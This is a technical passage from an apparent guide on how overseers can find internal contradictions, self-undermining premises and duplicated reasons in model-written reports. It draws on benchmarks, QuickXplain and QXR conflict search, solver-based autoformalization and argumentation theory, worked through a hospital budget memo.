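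Retries begin only if the first answer is yes, so they can't catch the 24% of contradictory documents that GPT-4o passed as clean. They also don't remove its false alarms, which occurred on 40% of the clean documents. Asking GPT-4o to review its own answer reduced false alarms to 14% of clean documents, but also reduced the share of contradictory documents it recognised from 76% to 67%. Tan and colleagues used older models and short texts, so a current model may gain less from retries on a report.

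### Planted and natural errors

Most of these scores come from planted errors. A benchmark from October 2026 gives reason to doubt that the scores carry over to natural errors. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) altered 257 AI conference papers to make 1,164 versions, each with one contradiction. They then tested whether systems that write peer reviews would mention the contradiction in an ordinary review.

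The researchers first had a model turn each paper into a graph of its claims, evidence and methods. A passage's distance is the number of links between it and the nearest main claim, regardless of where the two appear in the text. For each distance, they made a version of the paper with one passage altered to introduce a contradiction, so the contradictions range from main claims to increasingly minor details.

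The researchers' own system reads the paper three times, first to make an outline, then to take detailed notes on the evidence and possible weaknesses, and finally to write the review. When it wrote four reviews per paper, at least one of them identified the contradiction in over 70% of the versions with an altered main claim, about four times the rate of the next best system. Part of this lead came from using a different model, Claude Sonnet 4. When they put the same model into an older reviewing system, it improved considerably but still did worse.

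Every system found fewer contradictions further from the main claims, possibly because papers repeat those claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion. An altered claim therefore conflicts with several passages, while a changed experimental setting may conflict with only one. This pattern helps an overseer, since errors near the main claims matter most.

The same system did much worse on real mistakes. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, its reviews identified the exact error stated in 16% of cases and raised at least a similar concern in 26%. The best rival managed 9% and 18%.

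Lovering and colleagues found a similar drop. GPT-5 identified 12 of 25 errors (48%) that authors had corrected in later versions of their papers, compared with 64% of the planted errors in FIND. On 45 financial reports with errors that analysts had found, the best models' recall was only 7% to 11%.

The way researchers plant errors explains some of the difference. Human raters examined 50 of the contradictions from Teo and colleagues and judged that 34% didn't flow from one sentence to the next. A checker could notice the awkward wording without understanding the conflict. Natural errors are also the ones that authors, and sometimes reviewers, have missed, so the easiest to find are already gone.

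But the natural errors also differ in kind. Most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewing systems were designed for machine learning papers. A flaw in a proof may not contradict anything else in the text. Some withdrawal notes are vague. One mentions only a flaw in Lemma 9, and the judge model didn't count a review that questioned Lemmas 7 and 9 as an exact match. The errors in the financial reports mostly involve totals in long tables, and each error has an average of 19 relevant passages, compared with five in FIND.

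For an overseer, a score on planted errors is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate. How optimistic it is depends on how closely the report's errors resemble the planted ones. A contradiction between two plain statements resembles them much more than a wrong total across a long table does.

### How often model-written reports contradict themselves

The best available counts come from *TVIR*, which used GPT-5.2 to count the internal contradictions in reports from nine research systems on 100 tasks. A report scores 100 if it has none, 90 for one or two, 80 for three or four, and 70 for five or six. The systems averaged between 76 and 92, or roughly one to five contradictions per report. At that rate, an overseer needs to know where each contradiction is and whether the conclusion depends on it, because knowing only that a report contains one is of little use.

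The researchers suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. Their own system had the lowest score, 76, when running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It writes one section at a time and gives the model only the titles, summaries and subsection structure of earlier sections, so the model may not see a figure it used earlier. This could contribute to the low score, although the same system scored 83 with a different model.

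The counts also depend on how good GPT-5.2 is at finding contradictions. If a checker reports c contradictions with precision p and recall r, the real number is about c × p ÷ r. If it reports three with a precision of 52% and a recall of 64%, close to GPT-5's results on FIND, the real number would be about 2.4. With a precision of 50% and a recall of 11%, as on the financial reports, it would be about 14.

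## Contradictions among three or more claims

Comparing claims in pairs misses the contradiction in the hospital memo's budget, because any two of the three claims can be true together:

- M7 and M8 are compatible, because a budget of 10 million covers software at 6 million.
- M7 and M9 are compatible if the software costs no more than 5 million.
- M8 and M9 are compatible if the budget is at least 11 million.

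*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger groups of claims can also be contradictory even when every smaller group within them is consistent. The proof is about colouring graphs, but it also works for a staff rota. Suppose four doctors each work one of three shifts, and the rota includes a claim for each pair of doctors that the two work different shifts. These six claims can't all be true, because at least two doctors must share a shift. But any five can all be true, because the two doctors in the missing claim can share a shift. A checker would have to consider all six claims at once to find the contradiction.

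### Minimal unsatisfiable subsets and hitting sets

A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a contradictory set of claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. M7, M8 and M9 form such a set. The memo's ten claims are also a contradictory set, but not a minimal one, because the contradiction would remain without M5. A text can contain one minimal set of two claims and another of seven, so a minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest.

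Some claims belong to more than one conflict. Suppose an appendix to the memo describes the software as free. This contradicts M8, which now belongs to two minimal conflicts, one with M7 and M9 and one with the appendix claim. A hitting set contains at least one claim from every minimal conflict, so removing those claims makes the text consistent. Here M8 alone is a hitting set, and so is the pair of M7 and the appendix claim.

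The smallest hitting set is the repair that removes the fewest claims, but it isn't always the right one. If the software costs 6 million, removing M8 deletes a true claim and leaves a false one in the appendix.

### How QXR finds a conflict

He and colleagues' method, QXR (short for Query-eXplain-and-Repair), uses a language model as a judge of consistency:

1. Show the model all the claims and ask for a one-word answer, consistent or inconsistent. If they are consistent, stop.
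2. If they are inconsistent, narrow them down to one minimal conflict with QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004.
3. Remove a small hitting set for the conflicts found so far.
4. Go back to the first step with the claims that remain.

Checking each half of the claims alone would miss a conflict that spans both, just as reading a report in parts can. QuickXplain avoids this by keeping one half as background while it shrinks the other. With a judge that makes no mistakes, its search through the memo would go like this:

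| Claims the model judges | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| M1 to M10 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict to find |
| M6 to M10 | Inconsistent | M1 to M5 can go |
| M8 to M10 | Consistent | The conflict needs M6, M7 or both |
| M7 to M10 | Inconsistent | M6 can go, and M7 is in the conflict |
| M7 | Consistent | M7 doesn't contradict itself |
| M7, M9, M10 | Consistent | M8 is in the conflict |
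| M7, M8 | Consistent | The conflict also needs M9, M10 or both |
| M7, M8, M10 | Consistent | M9 is in the conflict |
| M7, M8, M9 | Inconsistent | M10 can go |

QXR would then remove one of the three claims. An overseer should probably stop before that step and ask which figure is wrong. If QXR removed M7, the memo would become consistent only because it no longer stated a budget. He and colleagues warn that a consistent set of claims may not be true, and that automatic removal can suppress a legitimate disagreement between sources.

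### How many questions the search takes

The search through the memo took nine questions. Testing every possible group of claims would take 1,023.

QuickXplain's advantage over checking every group of claims grows quickly with the number of claims. If the judge is always right, QuickXplain needs on the order of k log n questions to find a conflict of size k among n claims. The investment memos that Codex wrote for Luo and colleagues had about 63 claims each. For a conflict of three claims in such a memo, k log n is about 18 (with logarithms to base 2), though the actual number of questions can be a few times higher. By comparison, there are about 9 billion billion possible groups of claims. There are only 1,953 pairs, but comparing them would not reveal a conflict that depends on all three claims.

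No method could do much better. Each question has two possible answers, so q questions can distinguish at most 2^q cases. There are 39,711 ways to choose three claims from 63, so any method needs at least 16 questions in the worst case.

Repairing a text can be much harder than finding one conflict in it. A text with several conflicts may need several rounds of repair, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

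The saving also disappears when the conflict involves nearly every claim. He and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on parity (whether a number is odd or even). Suppose a report covers twenty years at a clinic. For each year, it states whether the clinic switched between open and closed or kept the same status. The final claim is that the clinic ended the period as it began.

These 21 claims are consistent only if the number of switches is even. If the report describes three switches, it contradicts itself, but removing any one claim would make it consistent. So would changing "switched" to "stayed the same" for any single year. The judge therefore has to follow the whole chain. Such problems are difficult for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, according to evidence cited by He and colleagues, who caution that this doesn't prove a limit on today's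 models.

Few reports contain a chain like that, but contradictory orderings are more common. For example, a text might place event A before B, B before C, and C before A. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models to order every pair in sets of 20 dated items. They estimated that producing a consistent timeline would require reversing 1% to 10% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, depending on the set, and 24% to 27% of answers from the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Newer models probably do better.

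### How well QXR works

He et al. tested QXR on sets of about 30 claims from three sources. VitaminC contains claims based on small factual edits to Wikipedia, FEVER pairs claims with evidence for or against them, and RAMDocs contains retrieved passages that give conflicting answers to a question. They compared QXR with a single prompt that asked the model for the largest consistent set of claims.

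The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reference set is the largest set of claims without a known conflict.

| Source | Method | Share of the reference set kept | Share of kept claims that are in the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Single prompt | 61.7% | 99.7% |
| VitaminC | QXR | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| FEVER | Single prompt | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| FEVER | QXR | 94.7% | 97.8% |
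| RAMDocs | Single prompt | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| RAMDocs | QXR | 85.4% | 88.7% |

With a single prompt, the model tended to discard far more claims than necessary, which suggests that it noticed a conflict without locating it precisely. Asking it to reason step by step or giving it examples generally didn't solve this. QXR kept more claims, but on RAMDocs it also let more conflicting passages through. It also isn't always better. On VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57.4% of the reference set with a single prompt and 96.8% with QXR, but on FEVER it kept 98.4% with a single prompt and 95.8% with QXR.

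These results provide little evidence about contradictions like the one in the hospital's budget. Every planted conflict in VitaminC is between two claims, so a pairwise check could in principle have found them all. The evidence that QXR can find conflicts among three or more claims is mostly mathematical, and the mathematics assumes a judge that makes no mistakes.

A real judge makes mistakes. If each of the nine verdicts on the memo had an independent 95% chance of being right, all nine would be right 63% of the time. A mistake in the middle of the search usually leads to the wrong set of claims, which an overseer can discover by reading them. A mistake on the first question is worse, because the search never begins. GPT-6 Sol failed to flag 31% of the contradictory documents in ContraDoc, which suggests that this could happen often.

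One precaution is to ask about smaller groups of claims as well, such as all the claims about money. QXR allows this, although He and colleagues tested only the full set. There is also some evidence that models judge better when they see less at once. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often write proofs with faulty steps that they reject when shown those steps alone.

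### Translating claims into logic

A different approach is to translate the claims into formulas and give them to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true. If b is the budget, s the cost of the software and t the cost of training, all in millions, the budget claims become

b = 10, s = 6, t = 5, s + t ≤ b.

The solver searches for values that satisfy every formula, which logicians call a model. No such values exist here, so it returns "unsatisfiable". This result is a proof, unlike a language model's verdict. A solver would also settle the clinic example immediately. On harder problems it can fail to reach an answer, in which case it returns "unknown" instead of a guess.

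Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained language models to write programs for a solver called Z3 and to revise them in light of its replies. They describe how a few solver calls can establish the relation between a set of premises and a claim:

- If the premises have no solution, they are inconsistent.
- If the premises have a solution but none in which the claim is false, they entail the claim.
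- If the premises have a solution but none in which the claim is true, they contradict the claim.
- If there are solutions of both kinds, the premises leave the claim open.

A checker has to test whether the premises are consistent before testing whether they entail a claim. If the premises have no solution, adding another formula can't create one, so the solver will refute both the claim and its negation, which is a sign that the premises contradict one another. From M7, M8 and M9, a solver could "prove" both that the hospital should buy the software and that it shouldn't. A checker that tested only whether the premises entail M10 would report the argument as valid.

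A similar test finds premises that are logically redundant, meaning that the other premises already entail them. The checker removes a premise and tests whether the others can all be true while it is false. If they can't, the premise is redundant. M6 would be redundant given M5, but only if the translation used the same symbol for hiring radiologists and enlarging the staff through recruitment, because the solver would treat two unrelated symbols as different options. The test is also useless while the premises are inconsistent, because M7, M8 and M9 together entail every other claim in the memo.

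Ganguly and colleagues made smaller models much more reliable by training them first to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts and then to prefer good attempts to poor ones. Across 37 benchmarks, the accuracy of the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of its solver calls that produced an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0%. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, that share fell from 16.9% to 5.5%.

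But a translation can be unfaithful even when the program runs and gives the right answer. Ganguly and colleagues point out that most tasks have no reference translation to compare against, and that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves the meaning of the text.

### Translation errors

Even a simple sentence can have several reasonable translations into logic. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, use the example "Every student passed some exam." One translation treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam. Another uses a single property, "passed some exam", which doesn't specify the exam, so a checker can't connect it to a later claim that nobody passed chemistry. A third adds grades. Translations also tend to omit background knowledge that a human reader would supply, such as that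 hiring is a form of recruitment.

Solvers and theorem provers accept many translations that change the meaning. Xu, Quan and Freitas measured this in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) on e-SNLI, a collection of short everyday inferences. With one of the methods they compared, the prover accepted 99.7% of the translations, but a language model judged that only 66.3% were also faithful to the source.

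They also show how repeated correction can make a translation worse. If a check rejects a faithful translation, the model revises it, and the revision may satisfy the prover but no longer match the text's meaning. This is a particular danger when looking for contradictions, because a model that keeps revising until the solver finds a solution may remove the contradiction the overseer wanted to find.

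Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, studied security rules such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model may translate this into a formula that requires one particular security protocol, that protocol plus a signed token, or any valid credentials. In an expert review of 20 cases, choosing the most common translation led in 25% of cases to a formula that allowed something the rule forbids, compared with 10% when a model was asked to pick the most consistent candidate.

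Their own method had no such failures in the 20 cases, though they found three in a further 152 statements. A solver first orders the candidate formulas from strictest to loosest. A language model then goes through them in order, and at each step judges only whether the cases added by the looser formula still satisfy the rule. This bounds the rule between formulas that are at least as strict and formulas that are no stricter.

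Such limits could also help check for contradictions, although Acar and Goldweber did not test this. An overly strict translation can create a contradiction that isn't in the text, and an overly loose one can hide a contradiction that is. The text is contradictory if formulas no stricter than the text conflict, and consistent if formulas at least as strict as the text can all be true together.

### Whether models notice impossible constraints

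When a solver finds no solution, either the translation is wrong or the original requirements are impossible to meet. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested whether models could tell the difference on 77 problems, 14 of them impossible. The problems included timetables and seating plans.

After a failure, Sarkar's system gives the model a minimal unsatisfiable subset of its own constraints. It finds this subset by deletion filtering, which is simpler than QuickXplain. It removes each constraint in turn and leaves it out if the rest still have no solution. This takes one solver check per constraint, but these checks take little compute compared with calls to a language model. The system then asks the model to correct a constraint that misstates the problem. If all the constraints are faithful, the model is to leave them unchanged so that the system can report that the problem is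 impossible.

In one example, a model had to draw up a five-day roster for six workers, but its first translation of the problem into constraints had no solution. The minimal conflict consisted of seven constraints, the staffing requirement for the last day and the six workers' shift limits. The model had made the staffing requirement stricter than the problem did. After the model relaxed it, the solver found a roster.

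When the weaker of Sarkar's two models received only the solver's ordinary message, it kept changing the constraints until it had invented solutions to 79% of the impossible problems, compared with 7% when it received the minimal conflict. The stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, invented none in either case.

Gemma could also detect impossible constraints without a solver. It gave false solutions to 3 of the 14 impossible problems when it had to answer immediately, but to none when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got 98.7% of all the problems right, compared with 89.6% for the best version of the solver system. The solver system failed mostly on scheduling problems, whose constraints involve counting, such as how many people work each day. It got none of these right without repairs, and a third right with the minimal conflict.

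So a solver isn't always the more accurate choice on small problems. Its advantage is that an overseer can inspect the formulas and needn't trust the search. A report of a contradiction should show the overseer each formula in the minimal conflict next to the sentence it came from. For the hospital memo, the overseer would compare four short formulas with three claims.

### Proving only what can be translated

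If one bad formula can spoil the translation of a whole argument, it may be better to translate only some of it. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) does this for logic problems that ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given some premises. A language model writes a proof and gives an answer. A theorem prover then checks each step separately, and the system keeps the steps that pass. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question using the premises and those steps. Otherwise, the system keeps the model's answer.

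On FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems, this method averaged 88.4% accuracy across five models. Translating the whole problem at once scored 77.5%, below the 80.9% the models achieved by reasoning without a prover. Part of the gain probably comes from giving uncertain cases a second attempt, since the prover could settle many of them from the premises alone.

Contradictory translations caused most of the method's mistakes at this final stage. Across four benchmarks, the prover changed 52 answers to the wrong label. In 41 of these cases, the translated premises contradicted one another, so the prover could derive any conclusion from them. Testing the premises for consistency first should catch many of these cases.

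Contradictions can be found by translating only part of a text, because adding the remaining claims can't make contradictory ones consistent. A faithful translation of M7, M8 and M9 is therefore enough to show that the whole memo contradicts itself. If the solver finds no conflict, however, the untranslated claims may still contradict one another or the translated ones.

### Arguments that resist translation

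Claims about quantities, dates, orderings and eligibility rules are usually the easiest to translate, though the scheduling problems show that counting can still cause trouble. Canoğlu and Qara note that their method is untested on arithmetic and on reasoning about time, possibility or necessity. Each of these would need its own translator and solver.

Vague and evaluative claims are harder to translate into formulas. M5 is the claim that hiring radiologists "costs too much", and a translator could write a different formula depending on whether the comparison is with the budget, the cost of the software or what other hospitals pay. Nothing in the memo shows which is right. A contradiction that appears under only one of these formulas is better treated as a question for the writer.

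Arguments whose premises support a conclusion without entailing it are the hardest to translate. Philosophers call them defeasible because new information can weaken them, and standard logic has no direct way to represent them. A translator could write the step from M2 to M3 as a strict rule that if forecasts show a doubling, the department needs a new way of handling scans. The solver would then derive M3 even if the premises included M1, the claim that nobody should rely on the forecasts. It would also correctly report that M1 and M2 are consistent.

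## Premises that undermine the argument they belong to

The hospital memo warns about forecasts (M1), reports what they show (M2), and concludes that scans need to be handled in a new way (M3). M3 depends on both M2 and the unstated assumption that the forecasts are a good guide to what will happen. M1 is incompatible with that assumption, so it can undermine the argument without contradicting M2.

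### Rebutting and undercutting

M1 is an undercutting defeater, not a rebutting one. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) illustrates undercutting with an object that looks red but turns out to be under red lights, which can make white things look red. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer evidence that it is. A catalogue listing the object as white would instead rebut the claim that it is red.

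The difference affects what an overseer should do next. If a survey of local doctors rebuts the forecasts, the overseer has to weigh the survey against the forecasts, and more forecasts could change the conclusion. If M1 is true, the forecasts provide no evidence to weigh, so collecting more of them wouldn't help.

### Three forms of the defect

M1 discredits the source of another premise. Pollock gives an example with witnesses. Smith says it is raining, and Jones says Smith is unreliable. Anyone who takes Jones's word loses the reason to take Smith's, so an argument can't rely on both, even if it is raining. Pollock adds a third witness, Robertson. Smith says Robertson is unreliable, and Robertson says Jones is. If we trust Jones, we must distrust Smith, but then we lose our reason to distrust Robertson, who says Jones is unreliable. There is no consistent way to decide whom to trust, so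 Pollock concludes that we should withhold belief, including about the rain.

A conclusion can also undermine a premise used to reach it. In another of Pollock's examples, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, so it probably does look pink, and if it looks pink, it probably is pink. But Robert becomes unreliable around pink elephants, so the conclusion removes the reason for believing him. Using a staff survey to conclude that staff answer surveys at random would be the same mistake.

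A general claim can apply to the argument made for it. If a sceptic argues that no argument ever gives a good reason to believe anything, by that standard the sceptic's own argument gives no good reason to believe its conclusion.

A general claim does less damage if it says only that an argument probably contains an error. In the paradox of the preface, which Pollock credits to David Makinson, an author is confident of every claim in a book but admits in the preface that at least one is probably wrong. The author can still be justified in believing each claim, even though none is more doubtful than the rest. Pollock points out that if the admission were a reason to believe none of them, the same reasoning would discredit almost everything people believe. If colour vision is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 10,000 judgments is over 99.99%, but each judgment is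 still worth trusting.

The reasoning fails when it moves from the whole book to a single claim. To show that one claim is false, a critic would have to assume that all the others are true, and then the book would no longer be likely to contain an error. So admitting that a few of a memo's figures are probably wrong doesn't undermine the memo. M1 is different because it leaves no forecast worth relying on.

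### Contraries and self-attacking arguments

Assumption-based argumentation is a formal system that can represent this defect. It has rules, which are taken as given, and assumptions, which can be attacked. Each assumption has a contrary, a statement that counts against it. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) give an example in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*. The assumption "let's have a picnic" has the contrary "a picnic is a bad idea". A rule derives that contrary from two other assumptions, that the forecast is bad and that no friends are around, so those two together attack the first.

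An argument attacks itself if it derives the contrary of an assumption it uses. In the simplest case, a rule derives the contrary of an assumption *a* from *a* itself. This case appears in an example in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025).

For the memo, let m1 and m2 stand for the first two claims, and let r be the unstated assumption that the forecasts are reliable enough to use. Two rules are enough:

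- m3 ← m2, r (if the forecasts show a doubling and are reliable, the department needs a new way of handling scans)
- contrary of r ← m1 (if nobody should rely on the forecasts, they are not reliable enough to use)

The memo relies on m1, m2 and r together, but m1 attacks r. Nothing attacks m1 or m2, so both are accepted, r is rejected, and m3 no longer follows. The self-attack is in the memo as a whole and not in the step to m3, because that step doesn't use m1.

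Someone still has to write the second rule, and a system can miss the conflict even when the relevant information is present. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) describes a framework in which an argument can attack another only through its own conclusion. A premise such as M1, from which the memo draws no conclusion, would count only as "undercutting information". The framework can still represent the attack if M1 also appears as a one-line argument, with M1 as both premise and conclusion.

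Many real caveats are weaker than M1, and Rapberger and colleagues study ways to give assumptions degrees of strength. In one of these, an assumption with an initial score of b and a single attacker of strength a ends up with a score of b × (1 − a). If r starts at 0.8 and M1 has a strength of 0.9, r falls to 0.08. A caveat with a strength of 0.2, such as "forecasts are sometimes a little high", would leave r at 0.64. The overseer has to supply the initial scores and strengths, and the formula only works out their consequences.

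### Why discarding the argument is not enough

Much of this work builds on Phan Minh Dung's argumentation frameworks, which are graphs of arguments and attacks. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks itself or another member and the set counterattacks everything that attacks a member. A self-attacking argument cannot belong to an admissible set, but it can keep other arguments out of one. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024 volume) gives an example in which an argument cannot be accepted because a self-attacking argument attacks it and nothing else can counter the attack.

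Contradictory premises are a serious problem because they can support an attack on any claim. In *A formal account of Socratic-style argumentation*, Caminada (2006) imagines someone who argues that John is a bachelor because he goes out every night, that he is married because he wears a ring, and that the earth is therefore flat. This argument shouldn't count against the claim that the earth is round. One fix in the handbook is to treat every argument that attacks itself as already refuted.

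Pollock tried a similar rule but found that it fails for the pink elephant. The rule rejects only the last step, which discredits Robert. It keeps the claims that the elephant looks pink and that it is pink, even though Robert's unreliability follows from the second claim.

Pollock's final method considers every consistent way of marking steps as accepted or defeated, leaving a step unmarked only if no consistent marking is possible. It accepts a step only if the step is marked accepted in all of them. If Robert's report is accepted, the argument defeats it. If the report is defeated, so is everything that counted against it, and it should be accepted again. Neither marking is consistent, so Pollock's method doesn't accept even that the elephant looks pink. Caminada agrees with this result but notes that other researchers dispute it, because the only argument against the elephant's looking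 pink defeats itself.

An overseer can repeat the simpler rule's mistake by deleting M1, the awkward sentence. The memo then reads well, but if M1 is true, the forecasts are still worthless.

It also helps to record where an argument first fails. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (Liao, 2026) shows that a graph containing only attacks can lose this information, because an attack on one part of an argument looks the same as an attack on everything built on that part. M1 indirectly removes the support for M10, the recommendation to buy the software, but a useful report would point to the step from M2 to M3. The writer could then repair that step, for example with evidence that waiting lists are already growing.

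### A procedure for finding the defect

These ideas suggest the following check, which a person or a model could carry out:

1. Mark each claim as one that the writer asserts, attributes to someone else, or supposes for the sake of argument.
2. For each premise that the main conclusion needs, note the source, method or inference that it relies on.
3. Suppose that one asserted claim is true, and work out what follows about the reliability of those sources, methods and inferences. Repeat this for every asserted claim, including the conclusion.
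4. If a needed premise or step loses its support, look for other support elsewhere in the text.
5. If there is none, report the claim that does the damage, the step it defeats and the conclusions that depend on that step.

In the memo, M7 states the size of the budget. If M7 is true, that gives no reason to trust or doubt anything else in the memo. But if M1 is true, M3 loses its support, and the memo has no other evidence for M3.

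The scope of a claim matters in the third step. If M1 had covered only forecasts made before 2020, the checker would need to know when the forecasts in M2 were made.

Checking claims one at a time can also miss an attack that depends on two claims together, as in the picnic example. Suppose a report cites a 2019 survey for its cost figures on page 3 and states on page 12 that the survey lost half its responses. Neither claim alone discredits the figures. Grouping all the report's claims about each source should catch many of these cases.

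For a memo with 63 claims, comparing every claim with every other in both directions would take 3,906 questions. The procedure needs about 63. It needs fewer if the checker starts with claims about evidence, because a claim about something like a price seldom gives a reason to doubt a source.

### The reductio as a false alarm

In a reductio ad absurdum, the writer supposes a claim in order to refute it. The memo could have argued for M3 this way: "Suppose the present system can cope. Then no patient would wait more than two weeks. But patients already wait three, so the system cannot cope." The writer only supposes that the system can cope, so the argument does not undermine itself by concluding that it cannot. A careless checker would treat the supposition as an assertion and report that the argument undermines itself.

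Caminada analyses a version of this in which one speaker borrows another's claim. A proponent expects a tax cut because politicians have promised one. The opponent replies that a tax cut would create a large budget deficit, which would bring a huge fine from Brussels, and "there goes our tax-relief". Written as one chain of reasoning, the reply contains both the tax cut and its denial, and many formal systems would reject it as self-defeating. But the opponent never claimed that the tax cut would happen. Caminada calls it a foreign commitment, a claim taken from the other side to show its consequences.

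The remedy is to track what each line depends on. In Caminada's system, each line of an argument has a list of the foreign commitments it depends on. A line with an empty list is the speaker's own, and only such lines can make an argument self-defeating. The same method works for the reductio about waiting times. "No patient would wait more than two weeks" depends on the supposition, while "patients already wait three" does not, so the conflict between them is a reason to reject the supposition rather than a sign that the writer is inconsistent.

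This bookkeeping can also expose a real defect. If the memo later used the two-week limit as a fact, it would rely on a claim it had already refuted.

A defender of the original memo could say that M2 is only a foreign commitment, aimed at a hospital board that trusts forecasts. The memo would then be a fair reply to the board, which would have to accept M3 or stop trusting the forecasts. But the memo would have no support of its own for M3, because Caminada counts a conclusion as justified only if it comes from an argument without foreign commitments.

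Models can mistake a claim that a premise reports for one it asserts. One argument in the collection by Cooper and colleagues has a premise about what a character believes. Claude Opus 4 highly rated an objection that treated the content of that belief as part of what the premise asserted, while the human experts rated the objection at or near zero.

### How well models find it

No one seems to have published a test of how many self-undermining premises a model finds when they are planted in ordinary reports. The closest evidence comes from tests of related skills.

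*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 problems, nearly all written in symbols. The problems involve rebutting, undercutting and undermining attacks. In this system, undermining means attacking a premise directly. In one of the twelve tasks, the model has to find where the support for a claim fails and which attacks are responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model overall, solved 82.4% of all the problems but only 57.5% of the problems in this task. With partial credit it scored 93.6 out of 100 on the same task, so even its wrong answers usually got most of the diagnosis right. The researchers didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

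Training a small model on such problems raised its success rate from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that involve changing an argument, for instance to defeat a claim. On tasks that involve analysing an argument, which is what a checker does, its success rate rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

These problems also leave out much of the difficulty of checking a real report. Their rules are explicit, whereas a reader of the memo has to notice that M1 is relevant to M2.

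*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether nine models would withdraw a conclusion when new evidence defeated it, using invented words so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Once they had accepted a conclusion, nearly all the models were better at handling evidence for it than evidence against it. Several correctly recognised that new evidence weakened a conclusion but kept it anyway. A checker might likewise notice that M1 counts against the forecasts and still accept M3, so it is worth asking separately whether M3 has any support left.

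A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could take reports that rely on a named source and insert a sentence that discredits that source. To measure false alarms, they could insert the same sentence about a source the report doesn't use, or attribute it to a critic whom the report then answers.

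## Duplicated options and repeated reasons

The hospital memo lists recruitment as two options in M4 and rejects it twice on cost in M5 and M6. This is harmful when a reader counts the duplicates as separate options or reasons.

### What double counting does to a conclusion

Suppose the memo gave two reasons to think the software is safe, each of which would triple the odds on its own. A reader who starts at even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) moves to 3 to 1 after the first reason and 9 to 1, or 90%, after the second. But if the second reason only restates the first, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%, so the reader would put the risk of unsafe software at 10% when it should be 25%.

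A reason triples the odds that the software is safe if it is three times as likely to be true when the software is safe as when it isn't. To weigh a second reason, the reader has to make the same comparison assuming the first is true. If the second reason only restates the first, it is then certain to be true whether or not the software is safe, so it doesn't change the odds.

Many pairs of reasons overlap only partly. Suppose a hospital that tries the software has a 90% chance of publishing a favourable report if the software is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. One favourable report triples the odds that the software is safe. A second hospital then publishes a report, with a 50% chance that it just copied the first. This report has a 95% chance of being favourable if the software is safe (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) and a 65% chance if it isn't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3). If it is favourable, it multiplies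 the odds by 95/65, or about 1.46, and a reader who started at 50% should end up at 81%.

These figures apply to convergent reasons. Counting a linked premise twice instead makes an argument look weaker than it is. If four linked premises each have an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If two of the four are the same claim, the chance is 0.8³, or 51%.

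Counting a criterion twice can also change which option wins. Suppose a memo scores the software 8 for cost, 8 for affordability and 4 for safety, and scores hiring 5, 5 and 8. The software wins with an average of 6.7, against 6.0 for hiring. But cost and affordability are the same criterion, and if the memo counts it once, hiring wins with 6.5 against 6.0.

Duplicated options do a different kind of harm. Rejecting recruitment twice makes the software look like a better-tested choice than it is. The duplicate may also take the place of a real alternative, such as sending some scans to another hospital, so a board that insists on seeing three options would get only two.

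### Comparing embeddings

Looking for duplicates takes the least computation when a checker compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The checker computes it for every pair of options or reasons and reports the pairs above a threshold, such as 0.8.

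Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, which makes it hard to find duplicates by embedding similarity. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) collected ideas for fitness products from people and models. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, especially apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. These two ideas had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions included sensors, tracking and an app. Any similarity threshold low enough to catch the fruit ideas would also merge the kettlebell and the rope.

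Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, found that embedding similarity was also a weak guide to repetition in model debates. Annotators rated how far arguments repeated earlier ones, and the correlation between their ratings and embedding similarity was only 0.195, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For a language model that read the same 200 pairs, the correlation was 0.553, but it labelled only 1.5% of them as substantive repetition, compared with 19.5% for the annotators. A checker could therefore use a model to decide which pairs an overseer should read first, but shouldn't rule out repetition in the pairs the model doesn't flag.

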